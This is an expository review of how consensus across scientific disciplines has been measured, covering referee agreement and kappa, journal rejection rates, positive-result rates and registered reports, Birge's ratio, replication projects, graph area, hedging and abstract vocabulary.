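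A journal's rule for doubtful papers can have a very large effect on its rejection rate, even when the level of agreement between referees stays the same. Suppose two referees read the same 100 papers. They agree on accepting 30 and rejecting another 30, and disagree on the remaining 40. A journal that accepts the disputed papers will reject 30 in total, about the rate in chemistry, while one that rejects them will reject 70, the rate in much of psychology.

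### The exchange of 1988

In *Scholarly Consensus and Journal Rejection Rates* (1988), Hargens used rejection rates over time to test whether a shortage of journal space explains why the rates differ between disciplines. He found that rejection rates were very stable and that changes in submissions had little effect on them. If space were the limit, a journal with room for 100 papers would reject 75% of 400 submissions and 87.5% of 800. Hargens argued that a model of how journals evaluate manuscripts could account for the differences between disciplines, and discussed how consensus might affect each part of that process.

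Stephen Cole, Gary Simon and Jonathan Cole replied in the same journal that rejection rates do not measure consensus. Stephen Cole restated their case in a comment on Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1991), a survey of research on reviewer agreement. He attributed the difference in rejection rates to the space available, how widely a field's papers are scattered over journals, and norms about whether it is worse to accept a bad paper or reject a good one. He considered the norms the most important.

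Cole thought that physicists and sociologists agree about equally little on new work, but that physicists publish it and let readers decide. He pointed to studies showing that other researchers rarely or never cite most physics articles, and to interviews in which English physicists said that the vast majority of papers in the journals they read were poor or insignificant. This is good evidence that a low rejection rate doesn't mean readers admire the published papers. It is weaker evidence that physicists disagree, since they might all have picked out the same few good papers.

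Cicchetti analysed 996 submissions, each with two reviews, to the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* from 1973 to 1977. The journal had a high rejection rate, and he summed up its editor's policy as "Go with the low". A paper had a 72% chance of publication if both reviewers recommended acceptance, or if one did and the other suggested resubmission. If at least one reviewer recommended rejection, the chance was 5.5%.

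Hargens's objection to the simplest version of the space argument still stands. A fixed number of pages can't produce a stable rejection rate when submissions change, so some journals must have adjusted their length to the number of papers they wanted to print. *Physical Review* fits his account well. Its acceptance rate averaged 77% from 1969 to 1986 and was 75% in 1986. The *American Anthropologist*'s rejection rate, however, rose from 65% in 1967 to 85% by the early 1980s, according to figures from Hargens that Cicchetti quotes.

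Cole's side is right that a rejection rate can't be used to measure consensus. Ruling out journal space as the cause doesn't establish that consensus is the cause, because a long-standing custom of rejecting doubtful papers would keep the rate as stable as a constant level of consensus would.

However, consensus may influence the custom. Physicists may be willing to publish doubtful papers because they trust their colleagues to recognise the bad ones, while sociologists may rely on journals to filter papers because they don't expect readers to agree on which are bad. Testing this would require a measure of consensus that doesn't depend on the journals' policies.

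### What kappa measures

Comparing two referees' reports on the same paper is a more direct test. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading, because two referees who both reject most papers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of papers on which the referees agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If the first referee accepts a share a of the papers and the second a share b, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 when the referees always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

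Suppose two referees agree on 82 papers out of 100.

| | Both accept | Both reject | They disagree | Expected agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each accepts 50 papers | 41 | 41 | 18 | 50% | 0.64 |
| Each accepts 10 papers | 1 | 81 | 18 | 82% | 0 |

The value in the second row is zero because knowing the first referee's verdict does not help predict the second's. The second referee accepts one of the ten papers that the first accepts, which matches her overall acceptance rate of 10%.

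Kappa can be misleading when used to compare fields, because equally good referees can get very different scores. Suppose every referee correctly judges 90% of good papers and 90% of bad ones, and referees make mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 82% of papers, because both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1). If half the submissions are good, each referee accepts 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only a tenth are good, each accepts 18% and kappa falls to 0.39. If none are good, each accepts 10% by mistake and kappa is 0.

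If nine-tenths of submissions are good, each referee accepts 82%, and kappa is again 0.39. A journal that receives an even mixture of good and bad papers will therefore seem to have better referees than one that receives mostly good or mostly bad papers.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem or the kappa paradox, as *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* explains. Xie (2013) considers kappa too unstable to be a general measure of agreement for this reason. Raw agreement is no better for comparing fields, because it is high whenever referees give nearly every paper the same verdict. Publishing all four counts is safest: the papers both referees accept, those both reject, those only the first accepts, and those only the second accepts.

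### Agreement in journals

Cicchetti collected figures for referee agreement at journals in psychology, sociology, law and medicine. Most were intraclass correlations, which give the same value as kappa when there are two possible verdicts and the order of the referees doesn't matter.

Most of the figures were between .19 and .44. The *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* had .19, the *American Sociological Review* .29 and *Social Problems*, a sociology journal, .40. In medicine and biology, the *New England Journal of Medicine* had .26, and the *British Medical Journal* and *Physiological Zoology* each had .31. The *American Psychologist* had the highest figure, .54, but a later sample from the same journal had .38.

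Both the hierarchy hypothesis and a simple split between natural and social sciences predict more reviewer agreement in medicine and biology than in the social sciences. These figures overlap too much to support either idea, but they don't refute them, because the journals had different acceptance rates, rating scales and ways of choosing referees. The comparison fits Cole's finding that reviewers of grant proposals agreed at least as much in economics as in physics.

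This comparison included no physics or chemistry journals. Physics journals often send a paper to one referee and ask for a second opinion only if there is a problem, so most papers have no pair of reports to compare. Of 933 papers that *Physical Review* accepted in 1987, 77% had only one reviewer. The share ranged from 67% in particles and fields to 87% in nuclear physics. Acceptance rates the year before were also lower in particles and fields (69%) than in nuclear physics (81%). Cicchetti predicted that referees would agree more in nuclear physics than in particle physics, but he had no data to test this.

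The most quoted evidence for high agreement in physics comes from a footnote by Zuckerman and Merton. Of 172 sampled papers that two referees judged for *The Physical Review* between 1948 and 1956, only five received conflicting recommendations about whether to publish. That is 97% agreement, compared with about 75% at two biomedical journals and 72.5% at a sociology journal.

The footnote gives the chance level for the other journals but not for *The Physical Review*. If the five disputed papers were the only ones that any referee wanted to reject, kappa would be about zero. If the referees also agreed to reject another 34, kappa would be about .91. The 97% agreement is therefore compatible with almost no agreement beyond chance or with nearly perfect agreement. The papers may also have been atypical if the journal sent only its problem cases to two referees.

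*Physical Review Letters* does use two referees from the start, but one report put their first-round agreement on acceptance or rejection at only 10% to 15% of papers. This can't be agreement in the usual sense, because two referees with the same acceptance rate who chose between two verdicts at random would agree at least half the time. Many referees probably gave no clear verdict, since the journal's editors wrote that for most papers the two reports were too equivocal to settle the matter. Neither physics figure can be compared with the ones from psychology and medicine.

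### Agreeing to accept and agreeing to reject

When one referee for the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* recommended acceptance, the other agreed 44% of the time, compared with 70% when one recommended rejection. Cicchetti found that referees also agreed more on rejection at three other journals in psychology and medicine. He noted a conjecture that referees would agree more on acceptance at journals with high acceptance rates, such as *Physical Review*. In *Peer review*, a later reply to commentators, he confirmed this for a major chemistry journal that accepted more than 70% of submissions.

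Acceptance rates alone would produce this pattern, so it does not show that chemists agree on what is good and psychologists on what is bad. Referees for the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* recommended acceptance 35% of the time. A second referee who decided at random at that rate would agree with 35% of the first referee's acceptances and 65% of the rejections. At a journal where referees accept 70% of papers, a second referee deciding at random at that rate would agree with 70% of acceptances and 30% of rejections.

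Demorest made this objection in a comment on Cicchetti's survey. After correction for chance, agreement at the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* was .14 for acceptance and .14 for rejection. These figures must be equal when there are only two possible verdicts, because in every disagreement one referee accepts and the other rejects.

Cicchetti conceded the point for cases where referees choose between two verdicts but argued that a difference can appear when they have more options. His example was a medical journal with six possible recommendations, where chance-corrected agreement was .44 for outright rejection and between .27 and .33 for the three kinds of acceptance. Demorest's figures for the *American Psychologist*, which had five options, showed almost no difference: .505 for accepting a paper as it stood and .517 for rejecting it. Referees at some journals may find bad papers easier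 to identify than good ones, but the contrast between chemistry and psychology is evidence of this only if the contrast remains after correction for chance.

### What a fair comparison would need

The largest synthesis of this research is a 2010 meta-analysis by Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel, which combined 70 agreement coefficients from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was .17, and the average for studies that used correlations was .34. Larger studies found less agreement, so some of the higher figures in the literature may be due to small samples. Two study characteristics significantly explained why the results differed, but field was not one of them. This doesn't support the hierarchy hypothesis, but the studies varied so much in other ways that a modest difference between fields could easily have gone undetected.

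Low agreement also results partly from how editors choose referees. Hargens, in a comment on Cicchetti's survey, noted that editors sometimes send a controversial paper to members of rival schools. If they always did so, and most papers were controversial, referees' ratings might be negatively correlated. The coefficient would then reflect both a real division in the field and the editor's choice of referees. An editor who used referees from only one school would get much higher agreement in the same field.

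Editors also remove many of the easy cases before any referee sees them. At the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, the editor rejected 333 papers without review and sent 996 to two referees over the same period. When Cicchetti recalculated agreement assuming that a second reader would also have rejected all 333, kappa rose from .24 to .34. That .10 rise equals the gap between the figures for the *American Sociological Review* and the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, so ignoring early rejections when comparing journals could create or hide a difference of that size.

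A fair comparison of reviewer agreement across fields would send every submission, even the weakest, to two referees who used the same scale and didn't see each other's reports. Few journals have a reason to do this, although some AI conferences have run experiments in which two committees judged the same papers. Published reviews are easier to get. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* used reports from *SciPost Physics*, an online journal that publishes its reviews, to measure agreement on each of those qualities separately. Separate ratings could show whether two physicists who disagree about publishing a paper dispute the correctness of its result or only its importance. At the time, the *SciPost* website appeared to be the only public source of such ratings for journal submissions, so the same method could not be used to compare theoretical physicists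 with sociologists.

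## Positive results and the consistency of findings

Hard and soft fields may also differ in the results they publish. Daniele Fanelli reasoned that researchers who share precise theories and strict methods have to accept whatever result they get. Where theory and method are looser, researchers have more freedom to choose which hypothesis to test, which data to exclude and how to interpret an ambiguous outcome. People tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe, so this freedom should raise the positive-result rate, which is the share of hypothesis-testing papers that report support for their hypothesis. The rate should therefore rise from the physical to the social sciences.

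Fanelli's *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* covers 2,434 papers in 20 disciplines. He found them by searching 10,837 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", and took a random sample when a discipline had more than 150 matching papers. He left out multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and found no suitable papers in mathematics. For each paper, he recorded whether it concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, fully or in part. If a paper tested several hypotheses, he coded only the first.

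Overall, 84% of the papers reported positive results. The rate was lowest in space science, at 70.2%, or about 2.4 positive papers for each negative one. It was highest in psychology and psychiatry, at 91.5%, or about 10.8 to one. After adjusting for papers with several hypotheses and for the difference between pure and applied disciplines, Fanelli found that the odds of a positive result were about 2.3 times as high in the social sciences as in the physical sciences, and 1.35 times as high in the biological sciences as in the physical sciences.

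Biology therefore falls between the other two groups, as the hierarchy hypothesis predicts. The individual disciplines follow the predicted order less closely. The table shows the rates of positive results that Fanelli's regression implies for single-hypothesis papers in 12 of the 20 disciplines.

| Discipline | Implied positive-result rate |
|---|---|
| Space science | 70% |
| Geosciences | 74% |
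| Environment and ecology | 77% |
| Plant and animal sciences | 79% |
| Physics | 85% |
| Chemistry | 85% |
| Social sciences, general | 87% |
| Molecular biology and genetics | 87% |
| Biology and biochemistry | 89% |
| Materials science | 90% |
| Psychology and psychiatry | 92% |
| Economics and business | 92% |

Biology is in the middle only on average. Ecologists and zoologists reported fewer positive results than physicists, while biochemists reported more than general social scientists. Storer had ranked biochemistry as hard as physics and zoology one step softer, so this indicator reverses his order within biology. But the sample has only about 120 papers per discipline, so the order of neighbouring disciplines could easily be due to chance.

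Physics and chemistry had higher raw percentages of positive results than general social science, but correcting for papers with several hypotheses reversed this order. About 18% of the social science papers tested more than one hypothesis, compared with 2% in the physical sciences. Fanelli suspected that authors who test several hypotheses often begin with one that they then reject in favour of another. The way authors present their hypotheses can therefore change where a discipline ranks.

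The gradient also came entirely from the pure disciplines, where the odds of a positive result were 2.2 times as high in the social sciences as in the physical sciences. In the applied disciplines, positive results were common everywhere and the ratio was 1.1 (95% confidence interval about 0.6 to 2.2), so a moderate gradient could exist there too. Fanelli suggests that pure and applied disciplines differ because applied researchers mostly test whether two things go together, while researchers in mature pure fields test claims about hidden mechanisms, which are more likely to turn out false.

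Fanelli also grouped the papers by what they measured. The odds of a positive result were about twice as high in behavioural studies of people as in behavioural studies of animals. The animal studies also reported positive results less often than physical and chemical studies of living things, although behaviour is presumably more complex. So complexity alone can't explain the pattern. Human participants may sense what an experimenter expects and act accordingly, which would raise the rate of positive results in psychology even if psychologists fully agreed with one another.

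None of the models reduced the error in predicting a paper's result by more than 5.1%, so knowing a paper's discipline helps very little in predicting whether its result will be positive. Disciplines can still be compared by their averages.

Fanelli coded the papers himself and knew which discipline each came from, so his expectations could have affected the result. An assistant agreed with him on 18 of 20 papers, which suggests the coding instructions were clear, but 20 papers are too few to rule out a slight bias. The search phrase could also have skewed the result. If astronomers mostly write "test the hypothesis" when they are about to reject one, and sociologists when they are about to confirm one, the gradient would partly reflect how they write. Fanelli thought this was unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

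### How two honest fields can differ

A positive-result rate depends on how often the hypotheses are true, as well as on how researchers treat their data. Suppose researchers publish every result and never adjust an analysis to get the answer they want. If a share π of their hypotheses are true, their tests detect a true effect with probability P (the statistical power), and they wrongly support a false hypothesis with probability α, the positive-result rate is

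πP + (1 − π)α

The table applies this to two fields that each test 100 hypotheses, with a power of 80% and an error rate of 5%.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 50 | 90 |
| True hypotheses supported | 40 | 72 |
| False hypotheses supported | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive-result rate | 42.5% | 72.5% |

The odds of a positive result are about 3.6 times as high in field B as in field A, a larger gap than Fanelli found between the social and physical sciences. Researchers in both fields are equally honest and use equally good tests, so the gap arises only because those in field B test hypotheses that are more likely to be true.

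We also can't tell from this which field has more consensus. Researchers in field B might test safe hypotheses because they have already seen the pattern informally, as Fanelli suspected happens in the softer sciences. Or they might have an excellent theory that nearly always predicts correctly, in which case the harder field would have the higher rate and the indicator would rank the two fields in the wrong order.

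Safe hypotheses can't explain the rate in psychology, however, because even if every hypothesis is true, the positive-result rate can't exceed the power of the tests. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* applies this argument to studies of whether repeating a statement makes people more likely to believe it. Of 129 studies that reported a statistical test of the overall effect, 96% found it. Even if the effect was always real, that rate would require an average power of 96%, whereas estimates of average power in psychology as a whole are below 50%.

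With a power of 50%, 100 tests of true hypotheses produce 50 positive and 50 negative results. To reach the 91.5% positive rate in Fanelli's sample, researchers would have to publish all the positive results and fewer than five of the negative ones, or turn some of the negatives into positives by reanalysing the data. This calculation is rough, because Fanelli counted partial support as positive, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

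Low statistical power should make positive results rarer in the social and biological sciences than in physics or chemistry, where measurements are less noisy. Fanelli found that they were more common, so something else must raise the rate of positive results by more than low power reduces it. His data can't separate the possible causes, which include safer hypotheses, flexible analysis and unpublished negative results.

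A positive result also means something different in physics than in psychology. Meehl (1990) pointed out that theories in soft psychology usually predict only that a difference exists or which direction it takes, while physicists test precise values. Suppose a physical theory predicts a value of 10.0 but the true value is 10.2. With a standard error of 0.2, the theory will usually pass the test, but if better instruments cut the error to 0.02, it will fail. Now suppose a psychological theory predicts only that a treatment raises scores, and the true rise is 0.2. With a standard error of 0.2, the test will usually fail to detect the rise, but with an error of 0.02, the theory will pass easily. Better measurement would therefore lower the positive-result rate in physics and raise it in psychology, with no change in how much researchers in either field agree.

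### The trend over time

*Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (Fanelli, 2012) extended the sample to more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007. The positive-result rate rose from 70% to 86%, and it rose faster in the social sciences and some biomedical fields than in the physical sciences. Fanelli concluded that research was becoming less pioneering, less objective, or both. If the positive-result rate measured consensus, these figures would imply that agreement had declined across most of science in under twenty years, which is hard to believe.

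De Winter and Dodou (2015), in *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, reanalysed the data from Fanelli's graphs. They calculated that the rate rose by 1.44 percentage points a year in the social sciences, 0.92 in the biological sciences and 0.65 in the physical sciences, and objected that the confidence intervals overlapped. This objection is weak because two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The gap between the social and physical sciences is about two and a half standard errors, which would normally count as significant.

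Their average rates are a bigger problem for the view that the gradient is due to the complexity of the subjects. Over the whole period, the rates were 78.3% in the physical sciences, 80.1% in the biological sciences and 81.5% in the social sciences. This is the expected order, but the gap is only about three points. Combined with the yearly increases, these averages would put the social sciences level with the physical sciences in about 1995 and about nine points ahead in 2007. This assumes that the rates rose in straight lines, so the dates are very approximate. But a gradient due to complexity should have been there in 1990 as well.

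De Winter and Dodou also searched the abstracts of more than 30 million papers from 1990 to 2013. The order of the sciences depended on the search term. The ratio of "significant difference" to "no significant difference" was highest in the physical sciences, while the ratio of "p < 0.05" to "p > 0.05" was highest in the social sciences. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. De Winter and Dodou concluded that the data did not support a hierarchy of the sciences.

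This is good evidence that automatic counts of such phrases are unreliable, but not that the sciences have no order from hard to soft. Physical scientists rarely report p-values. Of the physical science papers with a p-value between 0.041 and 0.049, 84% also counted as biological, and many of these were tests of medical equipment. The comparison therefore includes very little ordinary physics.

### Papers accepted before the results are known

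Psychologists have tested more directly how much of the positive-result rate comes from publication practices. In a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so a negative result can't prevent publication.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Like Fanelli, they coded the first hypothesis in each. It was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. This 52-point gap within one field is more than twice the gap between space science and psychology in Fanelli's sample.

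Some of the difference may be due to the choice of hypotheses, since psychologists may prefer registered reports when they doubt an effect or expect a negative result. Lower quality is an unlikely explanation. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports about equal in novelty and better in rigour. However, a novel hypothesis can still be likely to be true, so the ratings don't show how often the hypotheses in each group were true.

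Parapsychology is a useful comparison because most scientists believe its effects don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports*, a study of an early use of the format in parapsychology, found that 8.4% of tests in registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% in other papers. The lower rate is compatible with chance. *Study preregistration* found a similar gap using a later registry, in which researchers recorded their plans in advance but had no guarantee of publication. The rates were 16% for preregistered hypotheses and 46.6% for the rest.

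On these figures, ordinary publication and analysis may be enough to raise the rate of positive results from near 5% to more than 25% in a field with nothing to discover. Taken at face value, these rates would also rank parapsychology as a harder science than space science, which shows how badly the indicator can mislead. They are not strictly comparable with Fanelli's, though, because the parapsychologists counted every test and not just the first hypothesis.

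### The spread of repeated measurements

Another approach is to see whether studies of the same question get the same answer. Hedges, in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?* (1987), noticed that physicists and psychologists use essentially the same statistic to check this. Physicists call it Birge's ratio. If k studies give the estimates Tᵢ with standard errors Sᵢ, and T̄ is their average, weighted by 1/Sᵢ², the ratio is

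R = Σ[(Tᵢ − T̄)² / Sᵢ²] / (k − 1)

If the studies differ only by random error, R should be about 1. A larger value means that their results differ by more than their stated errors can explain.

Hedges took 13 reviews of the masses and lifetimes of subatomic particles, each covering at least ten studies. He compared them with 13 reviews in psychology and education on questions such as sex differences in spatial ability and the effect of school desegregation on achievement.

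| | Particle physics | Psychology and education |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio, all studies | 2.11 | 2.09 |
| Reviews with significant disagreement | 6 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Share of studies removed | 34% | 4% |
| Average ratio after removal | 1.43 | 1.32 |

The two sets were almost equally consistent. Hedges presented the comparison as an illustration and said that neither set was representative. With only 13 reviews in each set, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 1 in either direction. For six of the social science reviews, he also adjusted for expected differences between studies, such as the age of the participants, and this adjustment tends to lower the ratio.

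A larger problem is that the ratio measures disagreement relative to the stated errors. Suppose three laboratories report values of 10.0, 10.4 and 11.0. If each has a standard error of 0.5, the ratio is about 1.0 and the results look consistent, but if each has a standard error of 0.2, the ratio is about 6.3. Particle physicists can therefore get a high ratio even when their results agree to several decimal places, because their stated errors are smaller still, while psychologists can get a low one because their errors are large enough to hide real differences.

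But precise values can be inaccurate in the physical sciences too. Hedges cites a check of a 1961 metals handbook that found 25 of its 64 values for the thermal conductivity of elements were wrong by more than 10%, one of them by 245%.

The removal of studies may be better evidence of consensus than the ratios. The Particle Data Group, which compiled the physics reviews, leaves out studies that are preliminary, of poor quality or inconsistent with the rest. Physicists can discard a third of the measurements because they agree that a particle has one true mass, so at least one of two conflicting values must be wrong. Education researchers who get different results from two cities can't assume that either is wrong, because desegregation may really have worked better in one of them. The same ratio can therefore reflect measurement error in physics and an unsettled question in education research.

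### Replication by field

In a replication, researchers test an earlier claim again with independent data. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues report one of the largest such projects in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, which *Nature* accepted for publication. They started from a random sample of 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, and tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 of them. The typical replication had more than 99% power to detect an effect as large as the original.

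The project successfully replicated 49.3% of the papers by the usual criterion of a significant result with the same pattern as the original. For claims that could be expressed as a correlation, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the project selected only positive claims.

| Discipline | Papers tested | Replicated |
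|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63.1% |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% |

The three lowest replication rates are in psychology, business and economics, the fields that had the highest positive-result rates in Fanelli's 2010 sample. This fits his view that many positive results come from bias, but chance alone could easily produce differences this large between the disciplines. The economics rate, for example, is based on 24 papers and has a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 62%. The replication teams also chose papers partly by whether they had the time and money to repeat the study, so the completed replications are not a random sample.

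These figures are not a test of the hierarchy hypothesis, because they include no natural sciences. Tyner and colleagues note that earlier projects in the social and behavioural sciences also replicated about half of the findings they tested, and that a project in preclinical cancer biology had similar results. This is some evidence against a large gap between biology and the social sciences, but one area of medical research can't represent biology as a whole, and there is no comparable figure for physics.

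Replication rates depend more on the criterion for success than on the discipline. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, a wider gap than the one between economics and education. The lower rates mostly came from definitions that count a replication as a failure if its effect is much larger or smaller than the original. The highest came from pooling the original and new data, so the original result counts as part of the evidence for its own replication.

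Researchers can also disagree about whether a new study is a replication. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to examine political behaviour. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered to the original claim. Political scientists could settle that before collecting data if they share a theory of the effect, but otherwise they may still disagree after the results are in.

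## Graphs, hedging and other signs in the text of papers

To calculate a positive-result rate, someone has to read each paper and decide what it concluded. Visual features and wording are easier to count. Storer counted tables and authors' initials in the 1960s. Later researchers have measured the space journals give to graphs, the vocabulary of abstracts and the phrases authors use when they disagree. *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* adds measures of papers' length, titles and pronouns in twelve disciplines.

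### Fractional graph area

In 1984 the statistician William Cleveland compared 57 journals by their fractional graph area, the share of a journal's printed area that graphs take up:

fractional graph area = area of all graphs / area of all pages

If an article has ten pages of 500 cm² each and three graphs of 100 cm² each, its fractional graph area is 300/5,000, or 6%. Cleveland's journals ranged from 0% to 31%, mainly because some printed more graphs, not because their graphs were larger.

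Journals in the natural sciences gave more space to graphs than those in the social sciences. The social science journals often presented large amounts of observational data without plotting it, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference. The sample included four sociology journals, and the encyclopedia article *Statistical Graphics* confirms that graphs are rare in sociology. Mathematics journals also had less graph area than those in the natural sciences. Mathematics looks soft by Price's index and journal rejection rates too, but its small graph area is fairly easy to explain, since a proof usually has no data to plot.

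*Scientific Graphs and the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Smith, Best and colleagues, 2000) found a correlation of .97 between graph use and the rated hardness of seven disciplines. Across ten specialties within psychology, the correlation was .93. These are some of the highest correlations in the literature on the hierarchy.

The hardness scores are based on academics' opinions, so this correlation too may only reflect the disciplines' reputations. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) cites the study alongside Lodahl and Gordon's survey for rankings of this kind.

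Sampling error alone is unlikely to account for the result. If we treat the seven disciplines as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about .80 to .996. For the ten psychological specialties, it runs from about .72 to .98. But nobody picks disciplines at random, and with only seven of them, replacing one with mathematics could lower the correlation considerably.

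A high correlation also doesn't show that graph use rises steadily with hardness. Suppose three social sciences have hardness ratings of 1, 2 and 3, four natural sciences have ratings of 7, 8, 9 and 10, and graphs take up 2% of the page in every social science and 16% in every natural science. The correlation between graph use and hardness is still .95. Arsenault, Smith and Beauchamp (2006), in *Visual Inscriptions in the Scientific Hierarchy*, describe the relation as linear, but with only seven data points it is hard to tell a steady rise from a single jump between two groups.

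The result within psychology is more informative here because all ten specialties belong to one discipline, so a split between natural and social sciences can't directly produce the correlation. But psychology has a similar division between specialties close to biology and those close to sociology.

### Persuasive pictures or clean data

Smith and colleagues took their explanation from Bruno Latour, who argued that graphs are essential to science because they put phenomena into a compact, portable and persuasive form. A physicist who doubts a colleague's claim can check whether the points lie on the curve. On this account, graphs help to produce consensus because they let researchers settle a dispute by pointing to the data. Graphs also reflect existing consensus, since a curve can persuade only readers who accept the measurements and the axes.

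A simpler explanation is that some data suit graphs better than others. *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* (Sanbonmatsu, Cooley and Butner, 2021) quotes the psychologist Dean Simonton, who argues that results in the physical sciences are so clean and effects so large that authors can easily plot them. Error bars around a fitted curve may be tiny. Psychologists and sociologists get messier results, which they may have to put in tables with asterisks to mark statistical significance.

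In journals from 2005, scientists and social scientists used tables about equally often, but graphs were more common in the harder fields. The difference in graph use therefore doesn't just reflect a difference in the use of numbers. This fits both explanations. Social scientists might choose tables because they have no shared way to read a graph, or because a graph of their data would show no clear pattern.

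If Simonton is right, graph area measures how large effects are relative to noise. This ratio may influence consensus, since researchers can agree more easily on a large effect, but it doesn't measure consensus itself. Everyone in a field could agree that a treatment has a small and variable effect and still have little reason to plot it.

Custom also affects graph area. Applied behaviour analysts, who try to change people's behaviour in practical settings such as schools, prefer to analyse their data with line graphs. Their journals could easily have a large graph area for this reason, whatever other psychologists think of their theories.

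Changes in publishing make graph area unreliable for comparisons over time. Schwabish (2018), who counted graphs in the *American Economic Review*, points out that the journal stopped publishing book reviews after 1968. Its last volume with reviews had 1,523 pages, nearly 500 more than the first without them. Book reviews rarely contain graphs, so if both volumes had 40 pages' worth of graphs, the graph area would have risen from 2.6% to about 3.9% without any change in the articles. Evans and colleagues also note that online articles increasingly link to their figures, which makes the share of the page they occupy hard to define.

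### What a hedge can mean

Hedging is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "appears". In 1998 the linguist Ken Hyland published a book on its use in research articles. If authors hedge when they expect colleagues to object, papers in soft fields should contain more hedges. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* reports that hedging varies by field. It also describes a 2018 study by Chen, Song and Heo, who compared how often 24 fields used words from a list of uncertainty words, many of them hedges. The rates were highest in the social sciences, followed by medicine, environmental science and engineering.

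The hierarchy hypothesis predicts roughly this order, but the count covered every kind of uncertainty, including an author's doubts about a single experiment. Similarly, the information scientist Henry Small argued that an author who hedges when citing a paper suggests that something about its ideas is uncertain, not that the paper is wrong.

Authors may also hedge to be polite. An author who is sure that a colleague has made a mistake may write only that the result "may not generalise", particularly if the colleague might review the paper. The hedge then hides a disagreement. Two rival schools that each state their own theory as fact would use hardly any hedges, despite their disagreement.

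Sometimes the weaker wording is accurate. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues say that psychologists routinely write "often", "sometimes" and "tends to" because the effects they study vary between people and situations. If a therapy helps 60 patients out of 100, "the therapy tends to help" is correct, and every therapist might agree with it. Likewise, an author with a wide confidence interval should write "suggests".

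One of their examples separates the effect of a field's subject from the effect of its people. Lecturers in the social sciences and humanities said "uh", "er" and "um" more often than natural scientists when they taught undergraduates. The difference disappeared when an interviewer asked all of them about teaching, so it probably came from the content of the lectures rather than the lecturers' normal speech. An equivalent test of hedging would compare how much physicists and sociologists hedge when they write about the same topic. Even if the test showed that a difference in hedging came from content, the cause could be variable effects as easily as disagreement among researchers.

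### The vocabulary of abstracts

Evans and colleagues measured consensus without choosing particular words in advance. They reasoned that researchers who share theories and methods will keep using the same terms, while competing schools will each have their own. They used only the titles and abstracts of 167,959 papers, a 5% random sample of those published between 1991 and 2011 in physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, psychology, economics, sociology and political science.

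Their measure of consensus takes Shannon diversity (H), which Fanelli and Glänzel calculated for cited journals, and applies it to the words in a discipline's titles and abstracts. If V is the number of different words, the score is

consensus = 1 − H / ln V

The score is 0 if authors use every word equally often and approaches 1 if they use one word almost all the time. With a vocabulary of four words, shares of 25% each give a score of 0, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 0.32.

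They also measured what the sociologist Randall Collins called rapid discovery, the quick turnover of new results. They divided the abstracts into seven three-year periods and compared the vocabulary of each period with that of the one before:

rapid discovery = 1 − (words used in both periods) / √(words used in the first × words used in the second)

If each period has 10,000 distinct words, the score is 0.4 when 6,000 of them appear in both periods and 0.5 when only 5,000 do. A third measure, stability, compares the same periods but takes account of how often each word appears, so it is high when the most common words stay the same. Evans and colleagues expected a hard science to score high on all three measures, with common terms that stay the same and rare ones that change quickly.

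The natural sciences as a group scored higher than the social sciences on all three measures, but the order of the individual disciplines was less tidy.

| Measure | Position of the disciplines |
|---|---|
| Consensus | Natural sciences above social sciences; economics and psychology above sociology and political science |
| Stability | Physics, chemistry, mathematics, economics, biology, psychology, sociology, political science |
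| Rapid discovery | Chemistry highest; biology above physics; sociology and political science above economics and psychology |

Surprisingly, the vocabulary of economics was more stable than that of biology and nearly as stable as that of mathematics. Evans and colleagues suggested that the spread of mathematical models and statistical methods might explain this. A shared method can stabilise a discipline's language even if its members use the method to reach opposite conclusions.

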